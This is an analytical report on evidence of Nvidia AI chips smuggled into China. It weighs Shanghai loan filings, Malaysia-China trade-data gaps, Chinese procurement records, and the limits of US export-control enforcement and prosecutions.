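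By October 2026 the US government had changed its view and thought China had smuggled at least 115,000 chips, according to anonymous Bloomberg sources cited by Engadget. The sources gave no breakdown by model. The figure covers China as a whole, so it doesn't show that the desert data centres received their chips.

The officials' estimate may also not be independent of the cases already described. Epoch AI's entries for Super Micro and Megaspeed alone total 130,000 chips. If officials reached their minimum by adding up the chips in the same two investigations, it can't be used to check Epoch AI's list.

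### Hardware pledged for loans in Shanghai

Loan documents gave better evidence of chips inside China. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that several firms had pledged Nvidia hardware as collateral, so their loan papers had to describe the machines. The equipment was at the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang, the founder of Megaspeed.

Shanghai Shuoyao, one of the borrowers, got a 96 million yuan loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. According to The Straits Times, which carried Bloomberg's story, the collateral included a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips. Bloomberg looked up the serial number in a public warranty database and found that the model matched and that the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte had made the machine. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it.

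An earlier Bloomberg report traced 22 Dell servers from a sale in Singapore to a company in Shanghai. The servers contained H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Washington had restricted in 2023. Dell had sold the servers to Aperia, the Singaporean cloud company in the fraud case, and they appeared in filings by Shanghai Longteng. A source familiar with Dell's sale confirmed the serial numbers, according to Business Today's *Nvidia's banned H800, H100 and H200 chips found at Shanghai AI facility*.

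Dell said it had stopped all sales to Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about diversion, and Aperia denies wrongdoing. The 22 servers would hold 176 chips, less than 2 percent of the roughly 10,000 that Epoch AI lists for Aperia. They support the suspicion that some of Aperia's servers went to China, but they don't show that most did.

Longteng's filings also listed 52 Super Micro servers with H100 or H200 chips, according to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. A third borrower, Shanghai Kezhan, described other machines at the site. The table assumes eight chips in each Hopper server and counts each GB300 chip as one B200.

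| Company | Hardware | How Bloomberg knew | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 rack | Loan filing, with a serial number matched in a warranty database | 72 | about 180 |
| Shanghai Longteng | 22 Dell H800 servers | Filing, with serial numbers matched to a sale in Singapore | 176 | about 176 |
| Shanghai Longteng | 52 Super Micro servers, H100 or H200 | Filing | 416 | about 416 |
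| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 H200 servers | Company documents without serial numbers | 256 | about 256 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | One GB200 server | Description in loan documents | Not stated | Not stated |

Excluding the GB200 server, the total is 920 chips, or a little over 1,000 H100e. Bloomberg's later story attributes Hopper servers from Super Micro and Dell to a company called Shanghai Longjie. These are probably the same machines that its earlier report attributed to Longteng, so the table leaves them out.

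Bloomberg's reporters worked from documents and don't describe seeing the machines. A borrower might exaggerate its collateral, and, as the Super Micro case illustrates, someone can move a serial number from one machine to another. But Kezhan's lender, a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, stood to lose money if the hardware did not exist, and could presumably have sent someone to check.

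The filings cover only hardware that companies pledged for loans, so the site may hold much more. Shuoyao's loan of 96 million yuan hints at this. If a comparable rack cost 40 million yuan in mid-2025, as the distributor cited by the Financial Times claimed, one rack would be unlikely to secure a loan that large. The newer model may have cost more, but the company could also have pledged other equipment.

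Local media said the project was designed for up to 800,000 servers. If each held eight H100s, the total would be 6.4 million H100e, almost ten times Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled through 2025. Like the numbers from Xinjiang, this is a plan and is weak evidence of how many chips are there now.

It is also unclear whether every machine on the list arrived illegally. By December 2026 American chipmakers had received approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips, including H200s, to Chinese buyers, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The Blackwells are a clearer sign of smuggling, because they have always needed a licence and the Trump administration has said it is not shipping them to China.

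### Claims about DeepSeek and other users

The Shanghai filings identify the owners of the hardware but not the companies that trained models on it. The best-known claim about a Chinese laboratory concerns DeepSeek, whose models rivalled leading American ones in early 2025. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The official said the chips were probably clustered at DeepSeek's data centre in Inner Mongolia.

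The official did not say how many chips were involved and declined to say how the government had learned of them or how DeepSeek had got them. Nobody has published evidence for the claim. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters, and Nvidia declined to comment. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

The official also predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of American chips. If outsiders find no such traces, the official can say that DeepSeek removed them, so only evidence from the data centre could disprove the claim.

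Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (November 2026) reported that researchers had found "fingerprints" of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Even a reliable fingerprint would identify the type of chip but not its location. Chinese technology companies lease about 65 percent of data-centre capacity in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. A laboratory could have trained its model on Blackwells there without any chip entering China.

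Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's earlier models used a cluster of 50,000 chips (30,000 H20s, 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s), but it cites no source. Nvidia could legally sell H20s and H800s to China for part of the period. It never officially shipped H100s there, so at most the H100s would clearly have had to be smuggled, and only if they were in China.

The Israeli security firm Lava searched for DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that data-centre operators use to monitor their servers and sometimes leave open to the internet without a password. It found 32 B300 chips this way in the network of the state-owned carrier China Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

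Lava could not determine where the chips physically were. A carrier's network can extend to other countries, so the finding is strong evidence of the chips' type but weaker evidence that they are in China. The 32 chips would fill only four servers, but the method misses every operator that secures its monitoring software, so the total may not be small.

### Nvidia's argument about unsupported hardware

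Nvidia has long argued that smuggled chips are of little use in large numbers. It told the Financial Times that "trying to cobble together data centers from smuggled products is a losing proposition", because data centres need service and support that it provides only for authorised products. It told Bloomberg that building them this way was uneconomic when buyers could get Huawei chips locally. Jensen Huang once claimed that Blackwell systems were too big to smuggle.

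The GB300 rack in Shanghai is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim. Such a rack can weigh more than 1,500 kg and is about the size of a very large fridge, but somebody apparently got one into China. Eight-chip B200 servers were easier to smuggle, and buyers preferred them partly because they were simpler to maintain.

The evidence also counts against the economic argument. Buyers paid a 50 percent premium for smuggled B200s, and lenders in Shanghai accepted Nvidia hardware as collateral. According to Bloomberg, the plans for the Shanghai site called for more processing power per unit of energy than Huawei's chips could easily deliver. The buyers and lenders may have misjudged the costs, but they were risking their own money.

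Support is a more serious problem. Buyers told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that they worried about after-sales service, although some dealers offered three-year guarantees covering repairs. Companies can also hire their own staff, and Shanghai Shuoyao advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s. Tom's Hardware suggests this may be enough for small installations, but operators usually rely on Nvidia's specialists to get the most out of clusters of thousands of chips.

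The Shanghai report can't be used to test Nvidia's claim that large smuggled clusters work badly. The 920 documented chips belong to three companies and together fall short of ChinaTalk's 2,000-chip minimum for a frontier cluster. The loan papers also don't show whether the machines were running. Nvidia could be right, but nobody has publicly documented a large smuggled cluster that would settle the question.

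Poor support would reduce the number of usable chips even if no cluster failed completely. If a tenth of the working smuggled servers broke down each year and nobody could repair them, about 81 of every 100 would still work after two years, and an estimate based on deliveries would be almost a quarter too high. The true failure rate is unknown, and dealers who can use broken servers for parts would keep more of the others running.

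After Lava's finding, Nvidia argued instead that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket". It said that recent court cases amounted to less than half of one percent and that approved countries had tens of millions of its chips in service. But half of one percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, almost as many as Bloomberg found in the plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai. Court cases also exclude any smuggling that investigators have missed.

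## Customs data and Chinese procurement records

Customs offices and public buyers keep records whether or not anyone suspects a crime, so researchers can search those records for smuggling that no prosecutor has found. Court cases and news investigations, by contrast, start when somebody notices a particular seller or machine. Customs totals run to billions of dollars but rarely identify the chips. Chinese procurement documents often name the exact model, but the quantities researchers have totaled from them are tiny.

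### Comparing two countries' records of the same trade

A server flown from Malaysia to China should appear in official statistics twice, as an export in Malaysia's records and as an import in China's. If both countries record trade the same way, the two totals should be close. Economists call such pairs of figures mirror statistics and have long compared them to find goods that importers hide to avoid tariffs.

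*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares Chinese and Malaysian records of the server trade between the two countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is $3.2 billion, or 84 percent of the Chinese figure.

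Smuggling could produce such a gap between Malaysian and Chinese records because shippers have more reason to lie to customs in Malaysia than in China. In Malaysia, an honest declaration could alert officials and, since July 2025, would require a permit. In China, the trade is legal, and a company that declares its servers properly can reclaim the import tax and give its customers a valid invoice. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that the Chinese authorities often ignore grey-market imports, although they officially discourage purchases of American AI chips.

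A seizure in Malaysia shows how a shipment can appear in only one country's trade statistics. On October 15, 2026, customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $12.2 million, in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. According to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026), the shippers had declared them as electric components and had no permit to send them on to another Asian country, which officials did not name. If the servers had reached a Chinese buyer who declared them correctly, they would have appeared in China's server imports but not in Malaysia's server exports.

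The email in Lui's case suggests that smugglers did not necessarily hide every shipment from Malaysian officials. Malaysia required no special permit for chips during the first 18 of the 24 months that Juniewicz studied. Any restricted servers that traders declared openly would be included in the $0.6 billion and therefore excluded from the gap.

### Innocent explanations for the gap

Juniewicz says the pattern is "consistent with" smuggling, which is weaker than saying that smuggling caused it. Honest traders can also produce a gap between two countries' records.

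The most serious alternative explanation is that importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record the destination they know about. If a factory in the Malaysian state of Johor sold a server to a distributor in Hong Kong, who then sold it to a company in Shenzhen, Malaysia would correctly record an export to Hong Kong and China would correctly record an import from Malaysia.

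Malaysia makes servers on a large scale. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese market research firm, reports that the manufacturer Wiwynn began mass production of server racks in Johor in 2023. Super Micro began shipping from its new capacity there at the end of 2024, with output of up to 5,000 racks a month.

US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so sales through Hong Kong would be an innocent explanation only if the servers held no restricted chips. An analyst could check whether the servers took this route using Hong Kong's own statistics, which list re-exported goods by country of origin. If those showed about $3 billion of Malaysian-made servers going to the mainland, the remaining question would be whether the servers contained restricted chips.

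Origin rules can also hide smuggling. China should record a server made in Taiwan as Taiwanese even if smugglers sent it through Malaysia. Such a server would add to the gap only if the importer's papers listed Malaysia as its origin.

Some goods only change planes in Malaysia. Countries often leave such transit trade out of their export statistics, particularly when the goods stay inside a free trade zone. Malaysia's figures could therefore omit an ordinary server that passed through lawfully. If China recorded that server as coming from Malaysia, it would add to the gap between the two countries' figures.

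Classification is another possible cause. Customs officers file goods under codes, and the broad heading for computers includes both laptops and AI servers. A circuit board loaded with chips might count as a computer in one country and as a part in the other. In that case, Malaysia's recorded exports of computer parts to China should exceed China's recorded imports of parts from Malaysia by a similar amount. A smuggler who declared servers as parts would leave the same pattern, so finding it would show where the missing goods were recorded but not whether anyone had lied.

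Differences in valuation and timing explain little of the gap. Import values usually include freight and insurance, which might add 10 percent. If Chinese importers also declared the 50 percent markup that buyers were paying in mid-2025, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become about $1 billion, leaving $2.8 billion unexplained. China's imports averaged about $160 million a month, so a month of servers that left Malaysia in 2023 and arrived in 2024 would account for only 5 percent of the gap.

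### How many chips the gap could represent

Estimating how many chips $3.2 billion represents requires a price per chip, and the available prices come from allegations and customs valuations. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* describes a report by the technology news site The Information that a network in China and Singapore moved about 240,000 H100s, H200s and A100s, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. Reuters could not verify the allegation, but the figures imply a price of about $31,000 per chip, close to the prices in the American prosecutions.

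Malaysia's seizures provide two more prices. Besides the 30 servers in October, officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million on June 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The table assumes each seized server held eight chips and that the whole gap consists of AI servers.

| Source of the price | Price per chip | Chips that $3.2 billion would buy |
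|---|---|---|
| June 2026 seizure | about $22,600 | about 142,000 |
| The Information's allegation | about $31,300 | about 102,000 |
| Lui's purchase, January 2024 | about $35,300 | about 91,000 |
| October 2026 seizure | about $50,800 | about 63,000 |

The October servers cost more than twice as much each as the June ones, perhaps because they held newer chips, but officials have not named the models. If the chips were Blackwells, 63,000 of them would equal about 157,000 H100e. If the gap consists of H100s at Lui's price, it represents about 91,000 H100e. Both estimates would halve if half the money went on ordinary servers.

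Adding the gap in the trade data to the known cases would probably count many chips twice. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips cost about $1.7 billion, Epoch AI values the servers in Singapore's fraud case at $390 million, and Lui's alleged shipments were worth $300 million. If all of these went through Malaysia to China in 2024 and 2025, their total of about $2.4 billion would explain three quarters of the gap. The trade data therefore fit the suspicions about these companies, but they limit how much large-scale smuggling through Malaysia could remain undiscovered.

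The Information's allegation is harder to reconcile with the customs data, because $7.5 billion is about twice the value of all the server imports that China recorded from Malaysia. If the allegation is right, at least half of the hardware by value must have come through other countries, entered China under another description or arrived outside those two years.

### Taiwan's exports to Malaysia

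Taiwan's recorded exports of computers to Malaysia grew quickly in 2025. According to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025), Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of the year, compared with $4.877 billion in all of 2024. The figures came from official Taiwanese data that an X user had posted. Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025*, which drew on the same user's post, put January's imports at $1.12 billion, up 700 percent from a year earlier.

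Taiwan's export figures are an imprecise measure of GPU shipments because "computer systems" also include machines without any AI chips. For March, TrendForce puts these exports to Malaysia at $2.40 billion, while Tom's Hardware puts them at $1.87 billion, up 366 percent in a year. The two outlets may have used different product categories or different versions of the data.

Malaysia had good reasons to buy more computers. TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that Alibaba Cloud opened its third Malaysian data centre in July 2025 and that Microsoft was preparing to open three as part of a $2.2 billion investment. Megaspeed was rushing to buy that spring, and its purchases alone may explain much of April's record.

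From January 2024 to April 2025, Malaysia's recorded imports from Taiwan were about $11.3 billion. Even if every server in the $3.2 billion gap had come from Taiwan during those 16 months, the gap would equal only 28 percent of these imports. The surge in imports is therefore weak evidence of diversion, although it shows that Malaysia received enough hardware to supply a large smuggling trade.

The same problem affects estimates of how many AI chips each country has. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page presents a database of such estimates, updated in November 2026 and based on customs and production data. Raw customs records would still count a server smuggled from Malaysia to China in Malaysia's total, so analysts have to correct for smuggling separately.

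### Shipments that researchers traced

Commercial data companies also sell records of individual shipments, which can name the parties and the chip. C4ADS, the non-profit that examined Megaspeed's ownership, used such records in its September 2026 study, *Covert Compute*. It found 50 exports of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025.

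One Hong Kong company received $8.7 million of the $13.4 million in chips on a single day in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Some high-value entries had suspiciously round prices and lacked the weight or freight cost. Some chips went from Taiwan to Vietnam, which has testing facilities that could be a legitimate reason for the shipments. The list also includes processors from the family used in Nvidia's gaming cards, so the total value can't be converted into a chip count using H100 prices.

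C4ADS gives $4.6 billion as Megaspeed's total imports. Tom's Hardware also misread this figure as the value of the chips that had moved to China through the company.

All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public records, traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, through Vietnam and Malaysia to two Chinese companies. One trail led from Etron, a Vietnamese company that made shipments in July and October 2024, to Suzhou Etron Technologies in eastern China. C4ADS searched similar data for the same countries and years, so its 50 shipments may include some of these six.

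Serial numbers can connect a sale to a machine more firmly than a customs entry can. Gigabyte made the 72-chip rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai. On November 30, 2026, the company said the serial numbers matched shipments it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Malaysia's permit rule was already in force then, so if the rack left from Malaysia, either the government issued a permit for it or someone shipped it illegally, and Malaysian officials could check which.

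The same article reports that Reuters found Chinese central bank records listing up to $270 million worth of AI equipment that companies linked to Alice Huang had used to raise money. That amount would buy about 8,700 chips at $31,000 each, or about 4,400 at the mid-2025 Chinese price for a B200 server. Both figures far exceed the 920 chips identified in Bloomberg's reports, but the records may include equipment that China could import legally.

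### What Chinese public institutions bought

Chinese universities and government bodies publish many of their tenders and contract awards, and some of these documents list restricted chips by name. According to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted chips for 11.9 million yuan (about $1.7 million) in contracts from July 1, 2025, to January 15, 2026. The buyers were in six cities, from Changchun in the northeast to Kunming in the southwest.

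The price works out to about $30,000 per chip. If all 56 were H100s, they would fill seven servers. C4ADS says buyers often include the chips in large orders for many products, and that regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products handle many of the deals.

C4ADS's published examples vary in strength:

| Institution | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Four A100s | Contract awarded |
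| Peking University Health Science Centre | An Nvidia network switch, with Dell and Huawei equipment | Contract awarded |
| Minzu University of China | A facial recognition server | Contract awarded |
| Shanghai Maritime University | Two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards | Tender only |

Only the academy's record both names an AI chip and shows that a contract was awarded. The contract was for four A100s, which together have the computing power of about 1.3 H100s. The switch is subject to export controls because it connects chips at high speed, but it does no AI calculations. The Maritime University's tender shows only that the university wanted the chips.

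C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because they cover about six months and include only chips that the documents name. The argument is convincing, since a contract for "AI servers" can include H100s without naming them. But nobody knows what share of contracts name their chips, so the figure of 56 can't be reliably scaled up. A contract award also doesn't prove that the supplier delivered.

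An earlier C4ADS investigation that covered several years found more, with purchases worth $6.48 million, according to Tom's Hardware. C4ADS worked on it with the New York Times and reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents. Some of the buyers were on the Entity List for supporting China's military.

Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records from the Chinese government and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, a study for the business data company WireScreen. The study identified 374 companies in the supply network and found the A100 in 177 records, more than any other model. It also found failed tenders, supplier shortages and efforts to obscure purchases.

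The 177 records can't be treated as a chip count, because one might cover a single A100 and another a whole cluster, and a buyer who repeats a failed tender creates two records without obtaining any chips. But the failed tenders are useful evidence that the controls made chips harder to get, which a list of successful smugglers would not show. WireScreen also found that Tsinghua University in Beijing awarded contracts for A100s, H100s and RTX 5090 gaming cards between November 2025 and May 2026, so public purchases continued after the period C4ADS covered.

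### Purchases and routes that leave no record

Procurement notices can reveal buyers who never appear in American court cases, because a university in Kunming can order a chip without dealing with anyone in the United States. But private companies don't have to publish their purchases. DeepSeek or Alibaba could buy thousands of chips without publishing a tender, so the 56 chips provide almost no information about the companies that train China's leading models.

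Costello's records show that some PLA units bought through published tenders, but a classified contract would leave no public notice. Visible military orders could therefore fall because buyers became more secretive, even if they were getting just as many chips.

Comparing customs records also works only if smugglers declare their goods correctly in at least one country. If they declare a server as electric components in both Malaysia and China, the two countries' server totals will still agree. Chips carried in luggage or hidden in other cargo may appear in neither country's records. Juniewicz's comparison covers only Malaysia, so it would not detect servers that went straight to China from Thailand, where the buyer in the Super Micro case was reportedly based.

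## Why some shipments are detected and others are not

Shipments that leave no trace in customs or procurement records become public only if something else exposes them. The known cases therefore over-represent certain kinds of seller and certain years, and anyone using them to estimate the total number of smuggled chips has to allow for both biases.

### What exposed the known cases

Prosecutors publish the evidence that proves a scheme but often leave out what first drew their attention to it. Lui's bank records are the best public evidence of how much money his company received, but agents may have requested them only after something else made them suspicious. The table sorts cases by the earliest warning sign in public accounts, which may not be what started the investigation.

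| Earliest public sign | Cases | Shipments that this method tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier doubted the buyer | Super Micro's Company-1, the Zheng orders | Orders backed by a real data centre or convincing papers |
| Officers stopped goods in transit | Hsu's boards in Atlanta, two of the Florida exports, two Malaysian seizures | Goods that pass no officer with a reason to look |
| Officials noticed suspicious activity | Megaspeed | Unknown, because officials did not describe the activity |
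| Reporters or researchers searched records | The Shanghai data centre, Chinese resellers, university purchases | Private buyers who neither advertise nor borrow against their chips |

Suppliers see an order before anything ships, so they can be the first to report a suspicious one. But they lose a sale if they refuse, and an executive can overrule staff who object, as Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to do at Super Micro. A refusal leads to a prosecution only if someone reports it or agents later find messages about it.

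Bank transfers mainly help investigators measure the size of a scheme they already know about. Most international dollar payments pass through American banks, so US agents can often get records of a payment between two Asian companies. If a buyer pays a Hong Kong trader in yuan, the payment doesn't pass through an American bank, so the agents have no records to subpoena.

The role of informants is harder to assess because prosecutors protect them. In June 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed paying people who report export violations. Its paper *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models the scheme on the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which pays 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The Commission has paid out more than $2.2 billion since 2011, so the tips led to penalties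 of between $7 billion and $22 billion. A warehouse worker who saw someone put stickers on dummy servers could have reported it under such a scheme.

In the first years of the chip controls, the public learned about smuggling mostly from reporters. By the time CNAS published its study, six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, but none of the American prosecutions described above was public. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

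Reporters sometimes learned of cases before the government did. The officials whom Bloomberg asked about the Xinjiang data centres had not known of the projects. But the Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed the year before Bloomberg reported the gap in the company's imports.

### BIS's staff and inspections

BIS has a small staff to police exports of all goods with both civilian and military uses, including those bound for Russia and Iran. The figures below cover its enforcement arm. The staffing figure given for 2025 is from 2024.

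| Fiscal year | Enforcement budget | Positions | Officers abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $87 million | 247 | 12 |
| 2026 | $122 million | 299 | 25 |
| 2027, requested | $301 million | 669 | 65 |

The 2026 and 2027 figures come from *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026), testimony that the head of BIS gave to a House committee in July. He said enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The count of 25 officers abroad may include officials whom the 2025 figure left out, as well as funded posts that BIS has not yet filled.

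The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had about 150 criminal investigators in 2025, according to its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for agents doing similar work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations. The document's summary instead lists 26 cases and another 19 leads per agent. BIS wrote that the agents' workload "prevents them from addressing many potential violations".

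BIS asked for 193 more agents that year. Its 150 agents have 23 cases each, or about 3,450 in total, and the additional agents would have reduced that to about ten each. BIS requested $303 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million, but the House Appropriations Committee's *Final FY26 CJS Minibus Summary* shows that it received $235 million.

The 2027 request includes 290 more agents. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that the agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The House committee's bill raised BIS's funding, but by June 30 the Senate had not begun work on any of its spending bills, according to the American Action Forum's *A FY 2027 Appropriations Progress Report*.

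BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal 2024. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts 174 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong that year, against almost 1.8 million exports, or about one check for every 10,000 exports. Most of those exports were presumably harmless, so officers must have checked a larger share of the sensitive goods.

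BIS approved 642 end-use checks for China and Hong Kong over five years. When the auditors looked, 99 were still open in its system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the audit. The agency accepted the recommendations but objected that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

More checks in China would find few smuggled chips, because officers visit the buyer named on the export papers. If the papers name a company in Kuala Lumpur, officers have to go there to discover that the servers are gone. In 2025 BIS had officers in Singapore, Taipei, Hong Kong and Beijing, but none based in Malaysia or Thailand. According to an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026), BIS has 11 officers abroad, and one officer often covers several countries.

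Whom the government visits also depends on who is choosing. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns exports to Russia and Belarus, describes specialists searching millions of shipping records by hand, work a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One specialist looked at transactions up to a year old and another went back five years. They learned of rule changes, including the October 2022 chip controls, by email.

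BIS made 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. It rated 544 favourable and 38 unfavourable, and could not complete the other 94. Specialists had chosen which buyers to check because they seemed risky, so the results can't be applied to exports in general. The ratings may also be too generous. Specialists sometimes left out photographs and shipping documents when they sent a check to the supervisor who decided the rating, and a supervisor is unlikely to spot a replica without seeing the photographs.

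### From shipment to charge

Even when investigators find a scheme, the public usually learns of it years after it began. The table shows the time from the start of the alleged or admitted conduct to the first charge or plea.

| Case | Conduct began | Charge or plea | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | Second half of 2025 | at least 33 |
| Lui | 2023 | September 2026 | 33 to 44 |
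| Janford Realtor | September 2023 | November 2025 | 26 |
| Zheng | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 |
| Yuan | November 2023 | December 2025 | 25 |
| Super Micro | 2024 | March 2026 | 15 to 26 |
| Hsu | October 2024 | October 2025 | 12 |

Prosecutors can move faster when they have good evidence. The indictment of the three Super Micro defendants dates some servers to April and May 2025, and prosecutors charged them ten months after the last of those servers. But Lui bought his 27 itemised servers in January 2024, and a grand jury indicted him 32 months later.

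The table understates the usual delay for recent schemes because it can only include those that prosecutors charged quickly. A scheme that began in October 2024 and took 30 months to reach court would not appear until April 2027. The delays get shorter down the table, but this doesn't necessarily mean that investigators are getting quicker.

In at least five of the seven cases, charges came more than two years after the scheme began. A scheme that started in January 2025 was only two years old at the end of 2026, so if the earlier pattern holds, most 2025 schemes that will eventually reach court have not done so yet. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges, so new cases about 2025 shipments could appear until 2030.

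Epoch AI's list of public cases dates from April 2026, five months before Lui's indictment, so it could not include the roughly 8,500 chips that he allegedly sent in 2023 and 2024. The documented total for 2025 may also rise if the Super Micro trial covers more than the few weeks of deliveries that prosecutors have dated.

The count can also fall if a jury acquits or an inventory of Megaspeed's servers finds the missing servers. But investigators have far more undisclosed cases than disclosed ones. BIS opened 290 cases in the two years covered by the Russia audit and closed seven. According to the audit, a case generally takes four to five years to investigate and close.

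### Sellers within American reach

Every American prosecution involves a US citizen or someone who ran or worked for a business in the United States. Agents can search such people's offices, read their email and arrest them. They have not been able to arrest Chang, who lives in Taiwan, since his indictment. The only company charged is Hao Global, a Texas reseller, and no Chinese end user is a defendant.

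Evidence from inside China suggests that these prosecutions leave out a lot. The Anhui company "Gate of the Era" sold servers worth more than those in Lui's entire alleged scheme, but it does not appear in any of the prosecutions, though some of its stock may be part of the Super Micro total. If the company had bought only from a Malaysian distributor and paid through Hong Kong, American agents might never have had a document to work from.

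Direct purchases are probably the least visible. A Chinese technology company with a subsidiary in Singapore can order servers in its group's name without an American broker. Before November 2026, the subsidiary's imports might have needed a US licence because of its Chinese parent, but a shell company owned by a local director would have hidden that link. Investigators would then have to prove who was behind the buyer to show that anyone had broken the rules. They have been trying to do this with Megaspeed since 2024.

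Cases found by reporters are also biased, because reporters find shops that advertise, firms that file loan papers and brokers willing to talk. These are probably smaller and less careful than a supplier working for a single large laboratory.

Because of these gaps, a country's absence from the cases is only weak evidence that chips don't pass through it. The November 2026 rule requires licences for five countries, but BIS published no country-by-country evidence for the choice, as Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The list includes Brazil, though none of the public cases described above runs through it, and omits Vietnam and India, which appear in the shipping records that C4ADS traced. BIS may have secret evidence about Brazil, or it may have included the country as a precaution.

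### More smuggling or more policing

The run of prosecutions since 2025 could reflect more smuggling or more enforcement, and BIS officials have offered both explanations. Peters (2026), the head of BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress in February that violators "exploit our limited numbers by increasing their diversion activities" and that BIS was stepping up enforcement in all areas (*Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*). He was asking for funding, which gave him reason to stress both the threat and his agents' success.

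Extra funding can't explain the first wave of cases. Enforcement funding barely changed between fiscal 2024 ($86 million) and 2025 ($87 million), and Peters described the increase for 2026 as recent. By then prosecutors had already charged the ALX, Florida and Houston defendants. If more policing explains those cases, BIS must have moved agents from other work to chips. Peters said the agency had adapted by "focusing on priority areas".

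The rise in charges is weak evidence of a rise in smuggling, because charges can come years after a scheme begins. Five of the seven schemes in the table allegedly began in 2022 or 2023, but none led to a public charge until 2025. If one scheme had started every six months from October 2022, when the controls were new, and each had taken 30 months to reach court, charges would have begun in April 2025 and continued every six months, even with no change in smuggling or policing.

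Smuggling probably grew as well, but the best evidence for that comes from outside the courts. Chinese dealers sold about $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. This evidence doesn't depend on how many agents BIS employs, but it does depend on how much effort reporters put into finding it.

Fines are an even worse guide than charges. Kessler said BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But the three settlements he named, worth $383 million in total, concerned chip-making machines, design software, and microelectronics and car software, not the diversion of finished AI chips.

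### Finding chips after they have gone

Investigators can detect a shipment years after delivery, when it is too late to intercept it. In the Florida case, agents disrupted two exports, but 400 A100s had allegedly already reached China. Arresting the people behind a stopped shipment gives investigators their email and bank records, which can reveal the shipments that got through.

A trader who keeps shipping is much more likely to be found than any one of his shipments is to be stopped. If officers stopped a hypothetical 5 percent of shipments at random, a trader who sent 20, as ALX allegedly did, would have a 64 percent chance of losing at least one. If he kept records and agents could get them after that seizure, they could learn about the others.

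The American cases fit this pattern. Agents stopped about 2,500 H100e, nearly all of it in one order that Hsu placed with Lenovo. In the same cases, defendants admitted or prosecutors allege that roughly 39,000 H100e reached China, a total that includes only $510 million of the servers in the Super Micro case. Agents therefore stopped about 6 percent of the combined compute. Without the Super Micro case, the share would be about 20 percent, because that case is so large and its dated shipments all allegedly arrived.

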